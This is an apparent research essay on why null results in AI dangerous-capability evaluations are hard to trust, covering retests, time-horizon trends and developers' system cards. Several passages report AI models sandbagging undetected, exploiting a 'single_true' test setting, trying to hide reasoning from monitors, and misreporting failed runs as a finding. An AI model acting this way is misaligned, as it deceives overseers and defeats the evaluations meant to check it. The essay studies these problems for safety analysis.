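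Other reversals mix the two kinds. Google DeepMind reported in 2024 that its models solved 29% of InterCode-CTF, a set of hacking puzzles at about high-school level. Later that year the nonprofit Palisade Research reached 95% with simple prompting, standard tools and several attempts. But Palisade used newer models from OpenAI, so better elicitation explains only part of the difference. GPT-6 Astra's score of 99.9% on an interactive reasoning benchmark is hard to interpret for a similar reason. According to the software company MindStudio, OpenAI tested Astra with an adapter that preserves its reasoning between steps and compared it with older models tested under less favourable conditions. The older models might also have done better with the adapter.

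When the model really is the same, a retest gives a rough measure of how sensitive the first test was. If the first test found that the model could do a share *A* of the tasks, and the second a larger share *B*, the first test's sensitivity to an ability on any one task was about

*A* / *B*.

The true sensitivity may be lower, because the second test may have missed abilities too. For GPT-4 Turbo on the first group of memory flaws, dividing 5% by 71% gives a sensitivity of about 7%, so a single failure on one of those tasks was only about 1.08 times as likely if the model lacked the ability as if it had it. For Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench, the sensitivity was 44%, so a failure was about 1.8 times as likely if the model lacked the ability. Both results are weak evidence for a safety argument, and more runs would have added little because the failures had a common cause.

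### Results that are old when they appear

Academic papers often report on models that are already out of date. *Frontier Lag*, first posted in May 2026, examined 18,574 papers that test language models in medicine, law, programming and other applied fields. It compared the best model in each paper with the best one publicly available at the time of testing, using an index of general capability from the research group Epoch AI. The median paper's best model was 10.45 points behind, about 1.3 times the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released nine months apart. The lag was growing by about four points a year.

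The size of the gap depends partly on guesses about when testing took place. Only 18.4% of the papers whose full text the auditors could read gave a testing date. For the others, the auditors generally assumed that testing happened six months before publication. Among 746 papers that gave a date, the median gap was only 3.52 points. Authors who record their dates may also tend to use newer models, or six months may be too short an estimate, which would make the other papers look further behind than they were.

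The number of papers on very old models is also uncertain. The auditors counted 810 papers, out of 8,775 from 2025, in which the best model was GPT-3.5 or older. But only 174 of those papers named GPT-3.5 or GPT-3. Most of the rest just wrote "ChatGPT", which the auditors usually treated as GPT-3.5.

The elicitation is harder still to judge, because most papers don't describe it. Of the full papers on models that can reason at length before answering, 21.2% disclosed whether this reasoning was switched on. Yet the auditors estimate that 52.5% of abstracts drew conclusions about AI in general. To show why the omissions matter, the auditors give the example of a test that falls slightly short in nine ways. If each shortcoming reduces the model's performance to 90% of what it would otherwise be, all nine together reduce it to 39%. This assumes that the shortcomings are independent, and the auditors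 note that in practice they can partly compensate for one another.

The auditors didn't rerun any of the tests, so they don't know how many conclusions would change. A reader who finds a paper reporting that "AI cannot" do something therefore has good reason to check which model the researchers used. The auditors had expected papers with negative findings to rest on older models than papers with positive ones, but their analysis did not confirm this.

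### How long a null result stays valid

When a better model appears, a null result still holds for the model that was tested, but wider conclusions such as "AI can't do this yet" or "our next model won't need safeguards either" can quickly go out of date. LAB-Bench, a set of biology tests, came out in July 2024. According to Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*, by September OpenAI's o1-preview scored 75% at correcting laboratory instructions, against about 79% for human experts with internet access. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give the example of *Slay the Spire*, a strategy video game. Within six months, the best models went from struggling to beat it to winning more than 90% of the time.

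METR measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take on tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons on METR's mostly software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models now reach up to 27 hours, compared with about an hour in March 2025.

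Suppose a company decides that a model would become dangerous at eight times that horizon, or 216 hours. If the horizon doubles every *T* months, a safety margin of a factor *m* lasts

*t* = *T* × log₂ *m*

months. A factor of eight is three doublings, so the margin lasts 10.8 months.

| Doubling time | Margin of 2 lasts | Margin of 8 lasts | Margin of 32 lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 7 months | 21 months | 35 months |
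| 3.6 months | 3.6 months | 10.8 months | 18 months |
| 1.8 months | 1.8 months | 5.4 months | 9 months |

The first row uses the average rate for 2019 to 2025, which METR (2026) reported in January. The last row shows what would happen if the current pace doubled, which is plausible because companies increasingly use AI to develop AI. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a METR report on Anthropic that found capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. The 3.6-month figure probably already includes much of that acceleration. The calculation will be wrong if progress accelerates further or slows.

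It also assumes that the company knows how capable its model is today. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast a time horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. By March this seemed much too low to her, because METR had put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra 2026). But the 95% interval for that estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The uncertainty about the starting point was larger than a factor of eight, so it could have used up the company's whole margin. METR has since added harder tasks, and its November figure of 27 hours is close to Cotra's original forecast.

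Part of the problem is that somebody has to establish how long each task takes people. In January, METR had measured human times for only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the trend while allowing for errors in the human times. The doubling time moved by less than 10%, but a systematic error as large as the differences between people would shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With the company's margin of eight, that is the difference between having six and a half months and having fifteen. (If the company had set its danger threshold using the same faulty timings, much of the error would cancel out.)

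A factor of eight may not be the same amount of progress everywhere on the scale. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models, and found that tasks taking people between two and 30 minutes are nearly equally difficult for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. The relationship between task length and difficulty is steadier above 30 minutes, which helps a company whose model already has a time horizon of 27 hours. An old null result on short tasks could have become outdated almost immediately.

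The company's biggest assumption is that the dangerous capability improves as fast as software skills do. Epoch AI found the recent acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, and cautions that it may be weaker elsewhere. METR's update included work that requires more judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

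Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, goes further and argues that the trend badly overstates what AI can do in practice. He compares horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with figures for real work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolation implied.

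If Naam is right, the company has more than 11 months before its model can reliably do dangerous work that resembles ordinary research. But research is hard partly because its goals are vague and it takes a long time to find out whether an idea was good. Someone breaking into a network has a clear goal and knows at once when an attempt has worked, so METR's checkable tasks may be the better guide to that danger. A model with a time horizon of 27 hours also sometimes completes much longer tasks, so it may become useful to an attacker who can keep trying well before its horizon reaches 216 hours.

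For models that anyone can download, Mantell and Stewart give another way to estimate the time left. The best of these models score about as well on cybersecurity as the best closed models did six or seven months earlier. If that lag holds, people should expect a downloadable model, which nobody can withdraw, to reach a dangerous level of skill about half a year after a closed model does.

### A null result from November 2026

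Epoch AI has been testing whether AI can do its staff's jobs. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Epoch's Kelly Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from the group's daily work, and none met the standard for an employee on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% against that standard and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores.

The test in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) isn't a dangerous-capability evaluation, but it makes a good exercise because its design could have missed several things, one of them through the choice of tasks. Hong, Burnham and Bye describe an earlier round in October and mention that they dropped a simple chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try. Epoch now partly automates that work. Dropping the task is a sensible way to keep the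 benchmark difficult, but it means that the absence of any passes is partly due to how Epoch maintains the test.

The test was also small, with only 11 tasks in the October round. If a model fails 11 tasks drawn at random from a larger pool, the 95% upper bound on the share of the pool it can do is 24%. So Epoch could have found no passes even if a model could do a fifth of such work.

A model passes only if its work meets every requirement, so one that met 95% of them on every task would get the same headline result as one that met none. Hong, Burnham and Bye defend this standard on the grounds that Epoch would reject or revise a person's work if it fell short. That is a good reason if the question is whether AI can replace an employee, but the standard is a bad test of whether AI can help one, or of whether a person with bad intentions could finish what a model had nearly done. Under a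 lower standard, two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre.

Better elicitation, such as making the models revise, might also have helped, because they tended to settle for their first attempt. But they preferred their own output to better work by people, which suggests that asking them to check their work would not be enough.

In the October round, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. Astra then mistakenly reported these failures as a key finding about what the models could do.

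Epoch's result may not last long. The best average score was 65% in October and 82% in November. If the two rounds are comparable, the gap to a perfect score roughly halved in less than a month.

### Why known reversals give no failure rate

The known reversals don't show that most null results are wrong, because a reversal becomes known only when someone retests a model, finds the capability and publishes. Teams have more reason to repeat a test they suspect was poorly set up, and they have less to write about if the model fails again.

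Let *f* be the share of null results that a better test would overturn, *a* the chance that such a reversal becomes known, and *b* the chance that a confirmation does. The share of known retests that are reversals is then

*fa* / [*fa* + (1 − *f*)*b*].

Suppose only one null result in ten is wrong, and people learn of a reversal for half of the wrong results but of a confirmation for only one in 20 of the correct ones. Reversals would then make up 53% of the retests people learn of.

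The bias can also be in the opposite direction, because there could be many false null results, particularly for dangerous capabilities, that never come to light. Criminals and intelligence agencies have no reason to announce that they got a model to do something its testers could not. Companies may keep quiet about a reversal that would help attackers. They also withdraw old models, so outsiders can no longer check the original results.

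The BIG-Bench study comes closest to giving a rate at which later tests overturn null results, because Suzgun and colleagues chose their tasks by a rule and reported on all 23. Codex fell short of the average rater on 18 of them when it answered directly, and adding step-by-step examples to the prompt overturned at least 12 of those 18 results. But this rate covers only one model and one weak way of prompting it, on tasks chosen because earlier models had failed at them. We can infer little from it about a test in which specialists have spent weeks on elicitation.

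The known reversals show that competent teams can miss most of what a model can do, even on their own benchmark. To find out how often this happens, someone would have to draw null results at random, retest the same models as well as possible and publish every outcome. A precise estimate would take many retests. If three out of 30 results were overturned, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate would still run from 2% to 27%.

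## How developers report null results and act on them

Developers have to decide how to act on a null result long before anyone retests the model. They usually release a model with a system card, a document describing its tests and safeguards. If a developer concludes that the model lacks a dangerous capability, outsiders mostly have to judge that conclusion from the card.

### What the reports of 2025 left out

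*AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) argues that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published test results without explaining why the results meant that their models were safe. OpenAI's o3, for example, matched or beat human experts on three of its four biology tests and did well on the fourth. OpenAI concluded that its models were "on the cusp" of helping novices make known biological threats, but did not explain why it thought they couldn't do so already. Google DeepMind reported Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores on six multiple-choice tests without giving human scores for comparison. Stein-Perlman wanted the companies to say what results would change their conclusions.

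He also thought that developers were eliciting too little of their models' capability. On part of an AI research benchmark, Anthropic scored Claude Sonnet 3.6 at 0.21, while METR had got 0.51, though Anthropic noted that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's. Google DeepMind first reported about 0.15 on its only test of AI research, then about 0.72 when it recalculated the score to allow several attempts.

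One commenter defended the companies' high thresholds, arguing that the tests don't require long-term memory or learning on the job, so a model can score well and still be of little practical use. That may be right, but Stein-Perlman wanted the companies themselves to give this kind of explanation.

In a preliminary review of nine public reports on models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, Kaur found only one result that gave both the exact number of harmful outcomes and the exact number of trials, presumably the Claude 2 result of four prompts in 328. Without these counts, a reader can't even apply the rule of three. None of the reports included information on how strongly the trials depended on one another. The newest report dates from May 2025, so the review doesn't show how companies report now.

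### OpenAI's conclusion about new biological threats

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is more informative. OpenAI sorts dangerous capabilities into two levels, High and Critical. In biology, a model is High if it can meaningfully help a novice create a known threat. It is Critical if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one, or if it can complete the whole engineering process without human intervention. OpenAI treats Astra as High and concludes that it need not treat the model as Critical.

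The second conclusion is a null result based on four tests in which the model predicts the outcomes of laboratory experiments. OpenAI uses these tests as proxies for the ability to design new pathogens.

| What the model predicts | Astra | Version trained not to refuse | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| How well altered virus shells assemble | 0.528 | not given | 0.600 |
| How mutations affect a human protein | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
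| Which animals' cells bat coronaviruses can enter | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| How bacterial viruses and their hosts' DNA evolve (lower is better) | 13.13 | 12.58 | 9.40 |

Astra missed all four thresholds. The version that doesn't refuse also missed the three for which OpenAI gives that version's score, so refusals don't explain the result. The testers gave the model laboratory data and software tools, and three of the tests use unpublished results that it could not have memorised.

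It is less clear that a model with the Critical capability would have passed. OpenAI set the thresholds with advice from outside experts, 14 of whom it surveyed about the three new tests. It calls the thresholds preliminary and expects to change them. It reports no scores for expert pathogen designers or any other positive control, so a dangerous model might score below 0.60. An expert might also do the design work with specialised software and use the model for something else, such as coming up with ideas, which OpenAI lists as a separate bottleneck.

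Astra scored almost the same as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on two of the tests (0.528 against 0.529, and 0.42 against 0.43), although Astra is far better at hacking. Its skill at biological design may not have improved, or these tests may be poor at detecting improvement. The nonprofit SecureBio found some evidence of improvement. In its tests, early versions of Astra were the first models to generate designable proteins within the limits on time and computing power.

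Sandbagging is another possible explanation. OpenAI reports that Astra, when told to underperform in tests, could do so without its monitors detecting it. The absence of any sign of sandbagging in the biology tests is therefore weak evidence that Astra didn't hold back, though this finding doesn't show that it did. OpenAI tried different prompts and tools, and acknowledges that more fine-tuning might bring out more capability.

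The card therefore gives good evidence that Astra can't make these predictions to the standard that OpenAI set and weaker evidence that it lacks the Critical capability.

OpenAI also reported a final result from a test that it was retiring. For each problem, the model received five candidate proteins and had to say which would bind to a target. Astra and the version of it that doesn't refuse both scored 0.0%, far below the old threshold of 30%. Exactly one candidate in each set was right, so if the test gave credit for naming it alone, picking one at random would score about 20%. Even if the test had only 43 problems, one for each target protein in the data, random picking would get them all wrong only about once in 15,000 times. Astra's score therefore probably has more to do with how it answered, perhaps by naming several proteins or none, than with how much biology it knew.

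OpenAI retired the test partly because some earlier versions of the model had used a setting on the test machine, whose name contained "single_true", to infer that there was only one right answer. That flaw would tend to raise scores, so it can't explain a score of zero.

### What a reader needs to weigh the result

Kaur proposes a 22-item template for developers to fill in before they use a null result in a safety argument. Kaur designed it for tests that count harmful responses, so some items don't fit OpenAI's continuous scores. The table applies the template's main items to OpenAI's conclusion that Astra is not Critical in biology.

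| What the template asks for | What OpenAI reports |
|---|---|
| The harm and the threat | An expert creating a new threat, or a model completing the whole process |
| The elicitation | Prompts, data and tools, and on three tests a version that doesn't refuse |
| The number of trials | 1,100 virus shells, about half of 411 mutations, up to 105 pairings of virus and receptor, and 30 days of evolution |
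| How far the trials are independent | No estimate |
| The smallest effect that matters | A provisional threshold for each test |
| The chance that a capable model would pass | No estimate |
| The chance that a model without the capability would pass | No estimate |
| The prior odds and the costs of a mistake | Not stated |

The missing estimate of independence could matter a lot for the coronavirus test, which pairs only three viruses with 35 animal receptors. Suppose results for the same virus are only slightly correlated, with a ρ of 0.1. The usual correction divides the 105 pairings by 4.4, making them equivalent to about 24 independent ones.

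The card's most important omission is the probability that a capable model would pass. Suppose a capable model would pass each test half the time, a model without the capability would never pass, and the tests are independent. The capable model would then miss all four thresholds only one time in 16, so OpenAI's result would favour absence by 16 to 1. If the capable model instead passed or failed all four together, because they all depend on the same skill with laboratory data, the result would favour absence by only 2 to 1. These figures are invented, but the card has no information that would help a reader choose between them.

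Kaur says companies routinely build reference models with a known capability but almost never report how often their tests detect it. Publishing that rate would often need no new experiments. Doing so would be harder for tests involving new pathogens, because a suitable reference model may not exist and would be dangerous to create.

Under the last item in the template, developers should state whether the harm may be too rare for any feasible test to rule out and, if so, name the other evidence they are using. OpenAI comes close to this by describing its evaluations as a lower bound on what the model can do. But it still concludes from the missed thresholds that Astra isn't Critical.

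### Anthropic's comparisons between models

Anthropic makes a similar distinction between helping with known chemical or biological weapons, which it calls CB-1, and helping with new ones, which it calls CB-2. Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 had CB-1 capabilities but did not reach CB-2. It described this as "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models, and thought that without safeguards Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Significant help is not enough for CB-2, which requires the model to replace the highly specialised expertise that a well-resourced team would otherwise need. There is no obvious score at which help becomes replacement, so the conclusion depends heavily on expert judgement.

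For Mythos 5.1, the next version, Anthropic reached the same conclusion. It relied mostly on experts who tried to get the model's help, but only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. Even if the model had helped none of the three, the 95% upper bound on the share of such experts it could help would be 63%. In an automated test of RNA design, the model had two hours of tool use and a million tokens. A well-resourced team could easily use more, so a poor score would be weak evidence about what such a team could achieve with the model.

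Anthropic sometimes assesses other models by comparing them with a more capable one. It concluded that Claude Sonnet 5 was below its threshold for automating AI research because Sonnet 5 did worse than Mythos 5 on every automated evaluation. Stein-Perlman had criticised a similar argument in 2025, when Anthropic repeatedly pointed out that Claude Sonnet 4 was less capable than Claude Opus 4. That argument was weak because Opus 4 might have been dangerous too. The newer argument is stronger because Anthropic had judged Mythos 5 to be well below the level of its human engineers, and METR's testing supported that judgement. But if the judgement is wrong, the comparison doesn't show that Sonnet 5 is below the threshold.

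Anthropic changed its safety policy in February 2026 to give less weight to such thresholds and more to overall assessments of risk, according to *Section 2: RSP Evaluations*, an online summary of part of the Claude Mythos Preview system card. These assessments can change without a new test result. For example, when Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, it raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" because reports of incidents during cybersecurity evaluations had made the company less certain.

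In April 2026, Google DeepMind introduced "tracked capability levels" in some areas, alongside its existing critical capability levels. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses chemical and biological risks against both, and has separate sections on elicitation, outside testing and deliberate underperformance.

### Tests that models have outgrown

A test can produce a null result only while models still fail it, and models now pass many of the tests in biology. OpenAI uses four tests of laboratory troubleshooting to judge whether a model has High capability, and Astra exceeded the threshold on three of them. OpenAI is considering retiring two of those three because they may have become so easy that they no longer distinguish between models.

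Refusals make one of these scores hard to interpret. Astra correctly answered 38 of 60 questions about practical laboratory knowledge, or 63%, which is below the 80% threshold. But it also declined to fully answer about 16 of the others. OpenAI counts refusals as correct to get a cautious upper estimate, which raises the score to 90%. SecureBio leaves refusals out of its scores, which would give Astra 86%. Both figures are above the threshold, so a reader who saw only the 63% might have mistaken it for a null result.

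The same thing has happened in cybersecurity. OpenAI dropped two older hacking tests because they had become saturated, meaning that models scored too close to the maximum for the results to be informative. On ExploitBench, which asks a model to turn 41 known browser flaws into working attacks, Astra got the full score even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tested. OpenAI suspects that Astra achieved some of this from memory. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then remembered another and used that.

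Most test tasks are easier than causing real harm, so a model that scores high on them isn't necessarily dangerous, but its developer has lost a reason to believe it is safe. Stein-Perlman noticed that Anthropic had handled this inconsistently. For Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic said that one biology benchmark was saturated and no longer a valid way to rule out a capability. For Claude 4, it reported only that the models were below the threshold.

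Developers replace saturated tests with harder ones, but it is hard to find many good questions with unpublished answers. One of OpenAI's newer tests asks a model to predict whether an experiment will support a hypothesis. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) reports that this test uses 21 unpublished results from seven academics. Using unpublished results protects the test against memorisation, but the sample is small, and results from the same laboratory may be related.

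### When a developer cannot rule a capability out

A company arguing that its model lacks a dangerous capability might treat any test the model fails as sufficient evidence. A stricter rule is to apply the safeguards unless the company can rule the capability out, so it must apply them even when a test is inconclusive.

Anthropic applied this rule to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It said the model might have dangerous biological capabilities and gave it stronger protections, called ASL-3, without having established that it had those capabilities. The less capable Sonnet 4 did not get these protections. In June 2025, as its models approached the High level in biology, OpenAI described the safeguards, outside testing and security controls it was preparing.

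OpenAI used the rule again on 7 August 2026, when it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet new security requirements and began monitoring the model's reasoning and actions wherever it worked as an agent. On 1 September, OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it now believed the model was Critical. If OpenAI had waited for that conclusion, it would have worked with a Critical model for another 25 days without those controls.

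This case also counts against Stein-Perlman's expectation that test results would rarely affect what companies do, at least for results that suggest danger.

Requiring developers to rule out a capability before they skip safeguards also gives them a reason to test well. If a model's failure on the tests were enough, a company would benefit from poor elicitation. Under this rule, a test that might have missed the capability isn't enough, so the company has to improve the test or adopt the safeguards.

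The rule has drawbacks too. Stronger safeguards can block legitimate scientists and security researchers, and OpenAI says its monitoring of Astra uses significant computing power. The rule does little for downloadable models, because users can remove the safeguards.

A less obvious drawback is that the public learns little about what the model can do. If a company applies safeguards whenever it sees at least a 5% chance that a model is dangerous, outsiders who see the safeguards can infer only that the company puts the chance somewhere between 5% and 100%. The company also has less reason to find out more once the safeguards are in place. As a precaution, OpenAI treats Astra as High in biology, and it says that further laboratory trials may change this conclusion. The Active Site trial shows how much work such a trial takes.

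Finally, the company has to know that the safeguards work, and much of the evidence is also a null result. Testers attack the safeguards and report that few or no attacks succeeded, which leaves open whether better attackers would have succeeded. OpenAI faced the same problem in its tests of Astra's behaviour. Six days after publishing the card, it added a warning that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

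How a company acts on a null result also depends on what it accepts as ruling a capability out. OpenAI treated Astra as possibly Critical in cybersecurity while the evidence was still incomplete, but in biology it accepted Astra's falling short of four provisional thresholds as enough to rule out the Critical level. The difference may be justified, since Astra's hacking results were much closer to the Critical level. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, doubts that OpenAI's next models deserve the Critical label in biology either, but isn't confident that they don't.

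### Claims that still rest on null results

Developers still rely on models' failures in areas including new biological weapons and AI self-improvement. OpenAI assesses self-improvement with research tasks such as fixing bugs in its own experiments. In September 2026, it reported that Astra was below the High level for self-improvement. Astra had scored 78% on one set of 41 real bugs, equivalent to fixing 32 of them, which OpenAI says was below its threshold. With so few bugs, the 95% interval runs from about 62% to 89%, so the score is clearly below the threshold only if the threshold is about 90% or higher.

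The conclusion did not hold for long. Eleven weeks later, OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), and Mowshowitz quotes its finding that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached the High level. The September result could still be right, because it was for a different model. GPT-6.2 Sol, a smaller model released with Astra, remained below High, and that null result is still in use.

Developers also use null results to argue that they can monitor their models. OpenAI concluded that GPT-6 Astra can't hide complex reasoning inside ordinary-looking text. Its researchers gave the model a programming job and asked it to secretly solve a difficult mathematics problem at the same time. Astra solved problems, but the monitor always detected the hidden work.

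The test behind this null result was better designed than most, because OpenAI chose problems that Astra could solve when it didn't have to hide its reasoning. A failure couldn't be explained just by the difficulty of the mathematics. But the researchers had told the monitor to look for irrelevant mathematics. A monitor in real use has to recognise harmful plans that nobody has described to it in advance, which may be harder.

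### What outside testers can add

Outside testers can check a developer's null result with their own methods, and they have less to gain from a reassuring answer. But they depend on the developer for access. Britain's AI Security Institute tested how easily GPT-6 Astra might evade monitoring, but had too little time to finish testing the model as an agent. On some long simulated cyberattacks, up to 80% of the summaries of the model's reasoning were missing. The institute found that Astra had abilities that could help it evade monitors. Given the incomplete testing, it was right to make no claim about whether Astra would succeed.

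Testers may also see a different version of the model from the one the public gets. SecureBio tested pre-release versions of Astra, including one trained not to refuse. That version suits a test of what the model can do, but later training could still change the result.

The security company Irregular got a null result when it tested Astra against fully hardened targets, but OpenAI's own tests found successful attacks on hardened software. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges on finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware, but none of the seven hardest. Even if the trials were independent, seven failures only put the upper bound on the success rate at 35%. OpenAI's experts report giving Astra internet access, its highest reasoning effort and up to 64 copies of itself as assistants. In 29 hours it broke into a browser that lacked some of its usual protections, and after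 another 12 it had adapted the attack to the official release. It also broke into a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

The two teams may have used different targets and different definitions of "hardened", so OpenAI's result doesn't prove that Irregular's was wrong. But Irregular had tested Astra without access to the public internet, and someone who read only its report might have concluded that the model still couldn't compromise well-protected systems.
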